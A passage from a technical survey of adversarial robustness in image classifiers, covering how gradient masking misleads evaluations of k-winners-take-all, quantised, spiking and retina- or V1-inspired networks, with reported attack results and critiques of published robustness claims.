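The averaging replaces the jagged loss $J$ with a smooth one, $\bar J(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\, J(x+\delta)$. Its slope is

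$$\nabla \bar J(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\delta\,\big(J(x+\delta) - J(x-\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the loss is higher at $x+\delta$ than at $x-\delta$, the pair counts in favour of moving towards $\delta$. The jumps are part of this comparison because it uses only the values of the loss. On a rising staircase, for example, the slope is zero on every step, but points further up still have higher values.

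The description of the attack is ambiguous about how it estimates gradients. The text describes using finite differences, as in the formula above, but the printed formula averages the backpropagated gradients at the noisy copies. The two averages agree for a function without jumps but can differ for k-WTA, because backpropagated gradients include only the slopes on the plateaus, not the jumps between them.

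The attack reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 50.0%, the figure Tramèr and colleagues quote for the original claim, to 0.16%. The attack required a lot of computation, using two million noisy copies per image over 100 steps, but a white-box robustness claim sets no limit on the attacker's computation.

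Unlike in the example with 100 inputs, noise helps an attacker against k-WTA, because the plateaus are much smaller than the budget. Random samples of the permitted size cross many of the dense jumps meant to protect the network.

### Why adversarial training made no difference

Adversarial training with k-WTA scored 0.16%, far worse than the 43.6% that adversarial training with ReLUs had scored in the original tests.

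The cause is the attack used to generate the training examples. On a k-WTA network, PGD follows gradients that are valid only over tiny distances, so it rarely finds a damaging perturbation. The network then trains on images that are little more than noisy, and learns to resist those. Adversarial examples that PGD can't find never enter the training set, so the network isn't trained to resist them.

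Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defences. A network trained against an attack that doesn't reliably find adversarial examples won't resist a stronger attack. Thermometer encoding had failed in this way in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps might do harm directly, since large fluctuations in the logits could create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be right and confident.

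Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for the reader to find out whether k-WTA has a useful smooth approximation. They also left the reader an easier method to try, computing adversarial examples on a network with more winners, which fluctuates less, and transferring them to the sparser one. Xiao and colleagues may have been right that nobody could approximate their function layer by layer, but the attacker needed only a direction that raised the loss on average across the permitted region, and could measure that from outside the network.

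## 2017 to 2026: binary, quantised and spiking networks

Raising a sigmoid's gain without limit turns it into a step function, which has one value below a threshold and another above it. In this limiting case of saturation, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. In the example with 100 inputs, the gradient would be zero even in exact arithmetic, but the same small changes to the inputs would still reverse the decision.

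Engineers build networks from step functions mainly to save memory and energy. Training these networks by gradient descent and attacking them with gradients both require a substitute for the step's derivative. The attacker can use a different substitute from the designer's, and much of these networks' apparent robustness depends on which one the attacker chooses.

### Binary and quantised networks

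A quantised network restricts its weights, its activations or both to a few values. In a binarised network, both are +1 or −1. Quantising the activations turns each activation function into a staircase with flat steps, whereas quantising only the weights leaves the activation functions unchanged.

Training usually handles the step functions with a straight-through estimator, which applies the real step in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass, often only for inputs between −1 and 1. An attacker can use the same estimator, which amounts to the backward-pass approximation of 2018.

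Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed robustness as a third benefit of binary networks, after lower memory use and faster computation. They reported that binary networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks and, in the worst case, did about as well. Choosing the binary weights of a single layer at random sharply reduced the effect of iterative attacks. Attackers typically counter that kind of randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

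Galloway and colleagues also noticed that some binary networks masked their gradients much as defensively distilled networks had. This happened because the networks' scores were large enough to saturate the softmax. If the last layer adds up 1,000 terms that are each +1 or −1, even random signs typically put two class scores about 45 apart, and the softmax then gives the lower class a probability of around $10^{-20}$. To avoid this, Galloway and colleagues also tested binary networks with scores small enough not to saturate the softmax.

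Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that vanishing gradients made quantised networks look more robust than they were. When they multiplied the scores by a positive constant before computing the gradient, their attacks almost always succeeded against these networks. This scaling closely resembles the lower gain that Brendel and Bethge used in April 2017. Even with it, an attack on quantised activations needs a substitute derivative for the steps in the hidden layers.

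### Spiking neurons and the claim of inherent robustness

Spiking networks combine the step function with time. Each neuron has a membrane potential $u$, which rises and falls with its input, and it sends out a spike when the potential reaches a threshold $\vartheta$. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, give the usual model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, as

$$u_t = \alpha\, u_{t-1} - \vartheta\, s_{t-1} + \sum_j w_j x_{j,t}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t \ge \vartheta\\ 0 & \text{if } u_t < \vartheta. \end{cases}$$

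Here $x_{j,t}$ is the input from neuron $j$ at time step $t$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $s_t$ is the neuron's own output. The leak factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the potential carries over from one step to the next. The middle term lowers the potential by $\vartheta$ after a spike.

With a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9 and a constant input of 0.4, a spiking neuron's potential goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, and the neuron fires at the third step. With an input of 0.38 it still fires at the third step, so the output up to then is unchanged. With an input of 0.36 the potential reaches only 0.976 at the third step, and the neuron fires one step later.

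Most of the experiments below use direct coding, which presents the same image at every time step, for between 4 and 10 steps.

Researchers have often described spiking networks as inherently robust, and *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still describes them that way. The usual reasons are that the leak filters out noise, the threshold blocks small disturbances, and some ways of encoding the image are random. But a small disturbance can also trigger a whole spike if the neuron's potential is close enough to the threshold, much as JumpReLU amplifies changes that cross its jump.

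Random encoding makes attacks harder. With Poisson coding, each pixel spikes at each step with a probability equal to its brightness. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Its best attack fooled the network 42.3% of the time with Poisson coding and 100% of the time with direct coding. Poisson coding also reduced clean accuracy from 94.7% to 77.0%. Part of Poisson coding's advantage may come from noisy gradients, which an attacker could average over several encodings.

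### The attacker's choice of derivative

In a spiking network, backpropagation runs through all layers and all time steps, and multiplies in a surrogate gradient at every neuron it passes. The choice of surrogate matters most for neurons whose potential is far from the threshold:

| Distance from threshold | Triangle | Sigmoid | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.288 |
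| 1 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0066 | 0.0040 |

Suppose the unit with 100 inputs is a step function with its threshold at zero, so its sum of 5 is 5 above the threshold. The network is equally fragile whichever surrogate gradient FGSM uses. With the triangular surrogate, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. With the arctan surrogate, every element of the gradient has the right sign and FGSM reverses the decision.

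In a deep network, a wider surrogate isn't always better. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* explains that a sharp surrogate makes most of the gradient vanish, while a flat one no longer reflects how the loss changes. A flat surrogate gives a lot of weight to neurons that no permitted perturbation could switch.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect with AutoAttack's Auto-PGD. They kept the real spikes in the forward pass and changed only the surrogate in the backward pass. The table gives the attack's success rate on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. None of the three networks had a defence. Two are versions of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. One was converted from an ordinary network to a spiking one, and the other was trained with spikes from the start. The third network is a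 SEW-ResNet-18, a spiking residual network.

| Surrogate in the attack | Converted VGG-16 | Directly trained VGG-16 | SEW-ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 94.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Piecewise linear (triangle) | 93.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Gaussian | 93.1% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Rectangle | 90.2% | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Sigmoid | 41.7% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8% | 19.6% | 85.9% |

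An evaluator who chose the fast sigmoid would conclude that the directly trained VGG-16 resists more than 80% of attacks, when it resists about 5%. On CIFAR-100, raising the budget fivefold increased the fast sigmoid's success rate only from 17.8% to 19.7%, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. With arctan, the rate rose from 61.8% to 99.0%.

No surrogate was best in every test. The piecewise exponential did worst on the converted VGG-16 but reached 100% on both networks tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

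Xu and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between spiking and non-spiking networks. An evaluator who tests a spiking network only with examples generated on a non-spiking one is therefore likely to overestimate its robustness.

An attacker might instead smooth the spikes in both the forward and backward passes, but the smooth network can behave quite differently from the real one. Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, trained networks in smooth form and then restored the thresholds. On N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera, a network trained this way scored only 65.7% with real spikes. A modified training method raised that to 94.7%. Although these tests were not adversarial, they show why attackers should check their images on the real spiking network.

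### Many surrogates, or one fitted to the network

Many published tests use the same surrogate for the attack as for training. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, call this practice naive and use an ensemble attack instead. They run the same attack with 19 different backward passes and count an image as robust only if all 19 versions fail. Sixteen use triangular, exponential or rectangular surrogates of various widths and heights. The other three use a straight-through estimator, a derivative based on average firing rates, and a copy of the network with ReLUs in place of spiking neurons.

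The detailed results are for FGSM with a budget of 8/255 on an adversarially trained VGG-16. The network had 90% of its connections removed and had 89.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Backward pass | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator | 88.8% |
| Narrowest rectangle | 87.8% |
| Triangle used in training | 54.8% |
| Best single surrogate, an exponential | 50.4% |
| All 19 together | 41.1% |

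The ensemble succeeded on about nine percentage points more images than its best member, so different surrogates work on different images. The two weakest surrogates in the table were the rectangle, which ignores nearly every neuron, and the straight-through estimator, which treats all neurons alike, however far they are from the threshold.

Trying many surrogates multiplies the computation. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* instead fits a single surrogate to the network under attack. Its starting point is a finite difference. Push the potential $u$ up and down by a random amount and check whether the neuron changes its output. Averaged over normally distributed pushes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated slope is

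$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-\vartheta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the neuron's output. The attack sets $\sigma$ to the spread of the membrane potentials it measures while the network runs. If the potentials are widely scattered, the surrogate becomes wide enough to cover them. It also shifts the curve upwards by $0.5\sigma$, because most potentials lie below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

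The paper compared this surrogate with fixed ones on ResNet-18 networks trained with different surrogates. The attack was FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate in training | Attack with the same surrogate | Attack with arctan | Attack with the fitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rectangle | 29.3% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Triangle | 36.3% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Arctan | 66.9% | 66.9% | 82.1% |
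| Wide rectangle | 73.0% | 59.4% | 84.7% |

Knowing the designer's surrogate therefore gives an attacker little advantage. The designer chose it to produce useful weight updates, and it may not show which pixel changes would fool the network.

The fitted surrogate also strengthened PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 90.65% clean accuracy, raising its success rate from 28.2% with the training surrogate to 62.2%. But on an undefended VGG-11 with a budget of 2/255, PGD succeeded 39.2% of the time with the fitted surrogate and 48.1% with an earlier attack called HART, so an ensemble is still the safer test.

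Some spiking networks take binary input from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. An attacker can only flip a pixel in this input, not change it slightly. The paper's attack uses the gradient to shortlist pixels, then flips each one and measures how the network's actual output changes. With fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the input, it succeeded on 82 of 100 images from CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10.

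Xu and colleagues developed another attack that adapts the mixture of surrogates as it runs. It can also combine gradients from several models to fool both spiking and non-spiking networks with the same image. They report that it was three times as effective as Auto-PGD against groups of adversarially trained spiking networks.

### A saturation penalty for spiking networks

Jiang and colleagues' defence closely resembles the saturation penalty of March 2017. They use the triangle surrogate, which is zero when the potential is more than $\gamma$ away from the threshold, and penalise the share of potentials inside that range. If the distance from the threshold follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this share is

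$$\Omega = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+\gamma}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adds the average of $\Omega$ over all layers, channels and time steps to the classification loss. The argument is that the input gradient contains the surrogate of every layer as a factor, so smaller surrogates mean less sensitivity to perturbations.

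That argument concerns the surrogate, while the real spikes have no useful derivative. The penalty also has the same loophole as Nayebi and Ganguli's. With $\gamma = 1$, a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 48% of the potentials lie in the range. Multiplying every distance from the threshold by ten reduces that to 5%, but at a single time step no neuron changes its output, so the decision boundary does not move. The learnable scale and shift in the networks' normalisation layers would allow this. Whether training uses the loophole or really moves potentials away from the threshold is an empirical question.

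On CIFAR-10, under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the penalised VGG-11 kept 20.6% accuracy without adversarial training, while the best earlier defence in the comparison kept 8.6%. With adversarial training, the figures were 33.4% and 29.5%. The penalised network's clean accuracy was above 90% in both cases.

Several checks supported Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the robustness didn't come from gradient masking. PGD did much more damage than FGSM, attacks transferred from an unpenalised network did less damage than direct ones, and accuracy kept falling as the perturbation budget or the number of steps grew. The gradients in these networks evidently carry information, unlike those in Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks.

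The transfer result is weak support, for the reasons Tramèr and colleagues gave about k-winners-take-all. The headline figures also come from attacks that use one backward pass at a time rather than an ensemble. The penalty moves potentials out of the range of one surrogate, but a wider surrogate might still work, and the one fitted to the spread of the potentials would widen automatically. Until someone tests such an attack, 20.6% is best read as a loose upper bound.

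### Robustness from sparse gradients

Luu and Luu (2026) report in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* that some undefended spiking networks resist PGD better than earlier defences do. They attribute this to sparse gradients, in which many elements are zero. The finding first appeared in September 2025, and the version cited here is a revision.

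They trained SEW-ResNets and attacked them with FGSM and seven-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they quoted published results for SNN-RAT, a form of adversarial training for spiking networks.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet-50, undefended | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| SNN-RAT | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| SEW-ResNet-50, undefended | CIFAR-100 | 38.9% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
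| SNN-RAT | CIFAR-100 | 69.3% | 28.1% | 11.3% |

The undefended networks lost 19 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. Luu and Luu treat this as a trade-off in which sparse gradients hinder both the attacker and training.

One test of the explanation replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so all other positions get a gradient of zero. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly across the window. In a SEW-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the change raised clean accuracy from 73.8% to 75.8% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 34.3% to 25.7%. Accuracy under FGSM fell by only 1.3 points.

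This experiment can't distinguish robustness from gradient masking. Changing the pooling changes the network's function, so the decision boundary may have moved closer to the images. But it also gives PGD a denser gradient to follow, which would have lowered the accuracy even if the boundary had not moved.

Sparsity can reduce sensitivity in principle. To first order, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ per pixel raises the loss by $\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient, and a gradient with $k$ nonzero elements satisfies $\|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{k}\,\|g\|_2$. But the effect is modest at the sparsity Luu and Luu report, which is 29% to 38% inside the residual blocks. If 38% of the gradient's elements at the pixels were zero, the bound would fall by only 21% for the same $\|g\|_2$. The bound also applies to a true gradient, while theirs is a surrogate gradient.

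They also state a theorem that limits the density of the weight gradients in terms of the density of the input gradient. The proof divides one upper bound by another, which doesn't give an upper bound on the ratio, so the result doesn't follow as stated.

Luu and Luu checked for masking by measuring the length of the gradient in each layer. It was stable, so they concluded that the gradients were well defined. This rules out vanished or exploded gradients, but not gradients that point in an unhelpful direction. The fast sigmoid surrogate in Xu and colleagues' tests is never zero either, yet it made a network with almost no robustness look strong. Luu and Luu report no gradient-free attacks, transfer attacks or tests with a second surrogate. They note that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results, because the networks did comparatively better under PGD than under FGSM.

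Xu and colleagues' results give a further reason for doubt. Their undefended SEW-ResNet-18 still classified correctly, under Auto-PGD, only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly before the attack. For Luu and Luu's network, the figure was about 47% under PGD with almost the same budget. Both attacks used the same arctan surrogate, so the difference must come from the training, the strength of the attack or the encoding of the image.

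The encoding may be why the networks appear robust. Luu and Luu used phase coding, which writes a pixel's brightness as binary digits and sends them one per time step, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each digit is a step function of the brightness, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, as with thermometer encoding. Luu and Luu don't explain what the attack uses in place of this derivative. An attack that needs only the network's scores or labels would avoid the problem, and without one the checks don't establish that the networks are robust.

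### Adversarially trained spiking networks

Adversarial training also needs a surrogate to generate its examples, and its results depend on which surrogate the test uses. Xu and colleagues attacked four kinds of spiking network designed for robustness, using 40 steps of Auto-PGD with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Their attack success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so multiplying the share still classified correctly afterwards by the clean accuracy gives a rough robust accuracy.

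| Training method | Clean | Left by the weakest surrogate | Left by the strongest surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with extra generated images | 66.8% | 44% | 29% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 73.2% | 33% | 20% |
| HIRE | 89.0% | 61% | 1% |
| TIC | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

Friendly adversarial training uses the mildest examples that still fool the network. The two methods developed specifically for spiking networks are HIRE, which adds crafted noise to the input during training, and TIC, which controls how information is distributed over the time steps. Both kept almost no robustness, but HIRE would have appeared the best of the four methods under the weakest surrogate.

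Schmolli and colleagues obtained better results by first training an ordinary network adversarially, then removing 90% of its connections, converting it to a spiking network and continuing adversarial training. The spiking VGG-16 can be compared directly with the non-spiking one because they share their architecture, their connections and most of their training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD used all 19 backward passes on the spiking network.

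| Attack | Budget | Spiking | Non-spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 2/255 | 62.6% | 79.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 8/255 | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 8/255 | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 8/255 | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 36.3% | 32.7% |

The spiking network was 17 points behind at 2/255, the budget used in training, but slightly ahead at 8/255. Schmolli and colleagues caution that the white-box figures aren't directly comparable, since the spiking network faced 19 attacks for every one on the other network. They consider the gradient-free Square Attack fairer and point to the spiking network's 3.6-point lead after 5,000 queries. But the spiking network was behind after 500 and 1,000 queries, and the Square Attack left both networks with far more accuracy than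 Auto-PGD did. This means the Square Attack missed many adversarial examples, so the lead is weak evidence of greater robustness.

Increasing the number of PGD steps lowered the accuracy of one of the spiking networks gradually, from 27.9% after 10 steps to 25.4% after 40, which suggests that the ensemble's gradients were usable. Adversarially training the original network with a larger budget of 8/255 raised the sparse spiking VGG-16's accuracy under ensemble PGD from 26.1% to 40.0%, but its clean accuracy fell to 83.2%.

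The comparison was less favourable to the spiking network on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With all connections intact, the spiking VGG-11 scored 58.0% on clean images and the non-spiking one 57.7%. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, the non-spiking network scored 39.6%, while the spiking one scored 25.8% against the ensemble of attacks. The larger number of attempts doesn't explain the whole gap, because the spiking network scored only 34.7% even under a single attack that takes its gradient from average firing rates.

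## 2020 to 2026: networks modelled on the retina and visual cortex

Nayebi and Ganguli took their idea from the switch-like behaviour of a neuron's dendritic branches. By 2020, researchers were copying whole stages of vision. In primates, the retina sends signals through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus to the primary visual cortex (V1). The signals then pass through several further areas to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose neurons respond to objects. Neuroscientists have measured the early stages well enough to describe them with formulas, and several groups have put such formulas in front of ordinary convolutional networks.

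Researchers hope that a network that processes images more like a primate does will be as hard to fool as a primate. Recordings from monkeys and experiments with people only partly support this.

### A fixed model of V1

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first tested how well 30 networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and attacked the same networks with PGD. Networks that predicted the responses better tended to keep more accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. Three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the other 27, and without those three the correlation was 0.73.

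They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. An image passes through it in four stages:

1. Gabor filters look for stripes of a particular width and orientation at each of 56 by 56 positions.
2. Half of the 512 channels treat the result as a simple cell would, and half as a complex cell would.
3. Every unit adds random noise to its output.
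4. A small trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to the number the rest of the network expects.

A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

$$g(u,v) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2} - \frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f u + \varphi).$$

Here $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ along them, $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\varphi$ shifts them sideways, and the two $\sigma$ set the size of the patch. Dapello and colleagues drew these values at random from distributions measured in primates, and training never changes them.

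A simple cell applies a ReLU to the filter's output, so it responds only when light and dark stripes are in the right places. A complex cell squares and adds the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern gives one filter an output of $A\cos\theta$ and the other $A\sin\theta$, the sum is $A^2$ wherever the stripes lie. Neither kind of cell saturates, since both keep responding more strongly as contrast rises. Any robustness VOneNet has must therefore come from something other than flat activation functions.

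The noise imitates the variability of real neurons, which fire a different number of spikes each time the same image is shown. The variance of a neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean, so each unit adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals its activation. Dapello and colleagues scaled the activations to match the number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, which averages 0.324 in response to a stimulus. At that average, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.57, which is larger than the activation itself.

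### Where VOneNet's robustness comes from

Dapello and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a VOneNet version of it and two networks trained to be robust. One of the robust networks had undergone adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, and the other had trained on images with deliberately damaging noise or altered artistic styles. The corruption test uses 15 kinds of damage that no attacker designed, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. The attack column averages PGD results over several budgets in $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$.

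| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Noise and altered styles | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The last two rows show that robustness to corruption has little to do with robustness to attack. Training on noise and altered styles added almost 14 points on corrupted images but less than one under attack. Adversarial training added 36 points under attack and lost more than six on corrupted images. VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training under attack but gained only 1.2 points on corrupted images.

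Dapello and colleagues next removed one component at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the complete VOneNet.

| Component removed | Under attack | Corrupted images | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
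| Filters for coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Realistic mix of filters | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, VOneNet's accuracy under attack falls to about 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary network's. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and corruptions combined.

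These results also weaken the argument based on the original correlation between V1 prediction and robustness. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 about equally well but differ greatly in robustness. Replacing the realistic mix of filters with a uniform one made no difference to robustness under attack.

A defence that depends on noise may work only by obscuring the attacker's gradients, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each PGD step. Larger attack budgets eventually brought accuracy down to 0%. When they made the network deterministic by switching off the noise during the attack and at test time, it kept more than half of the robustness gain. Training with noise had apparently led the later layers to rely on features that survive it.

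The weakness of the evaluation is that its attacks were small. The $L_\infty$ budgets ranged from 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, to 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 that the adversarially trained network had been trained to withstand.

### The re-test at a standard budget

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 model in front of a small three-layer convolutional network. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD, and also with AutoAttack, at the usual budget of 8/255.

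They also tried replacing the V1 model with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelets. Wavelets are localised waves much like Gabor filters, but these were chosen by a mathematical rule, without measurements from monkeys. They added Gaussian noise to its output, of the same size for every unit.

| Front-end | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with its noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
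| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Wavelets with noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| None, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 model kept 9.5% accuracy under attack, less than a third of what adversarial training kept. Su and Kempe call this slight but genuine robustness, since an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero at this attack budget. However, a classifier that picked one of the ten classes at random would have 10% accuracy under any attack.

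The AutoAttack column gives the opposite ranking, with the V1 model slightly ahead of adversarial training. Every noisy network in the table kept far more accuracy under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. An image that fools a noisy network on one pass may not fool it on the next, which probably explains why a normally stronger set of attacks did worse. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower one is the closer estimate. The large gap suggests that a better attack could also reduce the 20.7% for wavelets.

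Su and Kempe didn't attack the original ImageNet networks, and their back-end was much smaller. The two studies are compatible, because noise can mask a very small perturbation without masking a larger one. VOneNet's front-end has 512 × 56 × 56 units, about 1.6 million. If an attacker shifts each unit by a thousandth of the standard deviation of its noise, and a later unit adds them all up with equal weight, the shifts total about 1,600 standard deviations. The noise totals only about 1,270, because it is independent across units and partly cancels. A shift that is undetectable in any single unit is therefore larger than the noise in the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small changes in 2014.

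Researchers still dispute whether the details of V1 matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues in its title that they do, but it measures robustness on corrupted images. Other groups have trained networks directly on neural recordings. According to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), one such network learned to classify ImageNet and predict recordings from macaque V1 at the same time, and came to focus more on the important parts of an image than on noise. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) separates the robustness of networks guided by neural data from their preference for coarse or fine patterns, which had been an obvious possible explanation.

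### Sampling an image as the retina does

A camera samples an image on a regular grid, whereas the primate retina packs its cones, the colour-sensitive cells, most densely at the centre of gaze and more sparsely with distance from it. V1 neurons at any one place also have receptive fields, the parts of the image they respond to, of different sizes. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the uneven sampling and the range of receptive-field sizes separately.

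The "retinal fixations" network resamples the image around a chosen point, enlarging what lies near it and compressing the rest. The "cortical fixations" network takes four square crops around the point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, shrinks them all to 40 by 40 and sends each through its own branch. At test time both networks average their scores over five fixed points, four near the corners and one in the middle. On clean ImageNet images, the retinal network was 62.9% accurate, compared with 61.3% for the better of two baselines and 56.3% for the cortical network.

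Both mechanisms raised accuracy under attack by up to about 30 percentage points for $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.02 (about 5/255) or less, though the gain varied with the dataset and the attack and was close to zero in some tests. At larger budgets the mechanisms made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of every network without adversarial training fell to roughly 0% at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and adversarial training was better throughout.

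Vuyyuru and colleagues looked for gradient masking more thoroughly than most designers of defences have:

- With a large enough budget, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.
- PGD with several steps always did at least as much damage as FGSM.
- PGD did more damage than the label-only Boundary Attack, a transfer attack and an attack with an approximate backward pass.
- Running PGD for up to 1,000 small steps hardly lowered accuracy further.

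The networks also use no randomness at test time, and resampling an image is a smooth operation. Little in the design could therefore hide a gradient, so the benefit, though small, is probably real.

To find the source of the robustness, Vuyyuru and colleagues tried simpler versions of the two mechanisms. Shrinking the image evenly and enlarging it again made the network less robust, so the uneven sampling must matter. Splitting a network into branches that all used the same scale didn't help. Blurring the image helped a little, and shrinking a large crop helped more. They suspect that uneven sampling and multiple scales both push the network towards large features, which small perturbations affect less.

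They also noticed that the benefit seemed to end roughly where the perturbations became visible, and speculated that the brain might have a separate mechanism for detecting larger changes. That would explain why copying the eye helps only against small perturbations, but the idea is based on a preliminary look at the images and no tests on people.

More recent work studies other features of early vision. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) attributes robustness to the direct electrical connections between neighbouring retinal cells. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) uses a model constrained by a map of the real connections between the fly's neurons.

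### Divisive normalisation, a different kind of saturation

Real visual neurons do saturate. Many respond strongly to a small rise in contrast when the contrast is low and hardly at all when it is high. The standard model of this is divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. If $x_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, and $n$ is the length of the vector of all inputs in the neighbourhood, a simple version is

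$$r_i = \frac{x_i}{\sigma + n}.$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets the contrast at which the response reaches half its maximum. Raising the image's contrast multiplies every $x_i$ by the same factor. The total response is $n/(\sigma+n)$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

This differs from the saturation in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. A saturated sigmoid is flat for any small change in its input. A normalised group of neurons is flat only for changes in overall contrast. Differentiating the formula gives a slope of $\sigma/(\sigma+n)^2$ for a change that scales all the inputs together, and $1/(\sigma+n)$ for a change that alters the pattern while keeping its strength. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the values are:

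| Contrast $n$ | Total response | Slope for contrast | Slope for pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
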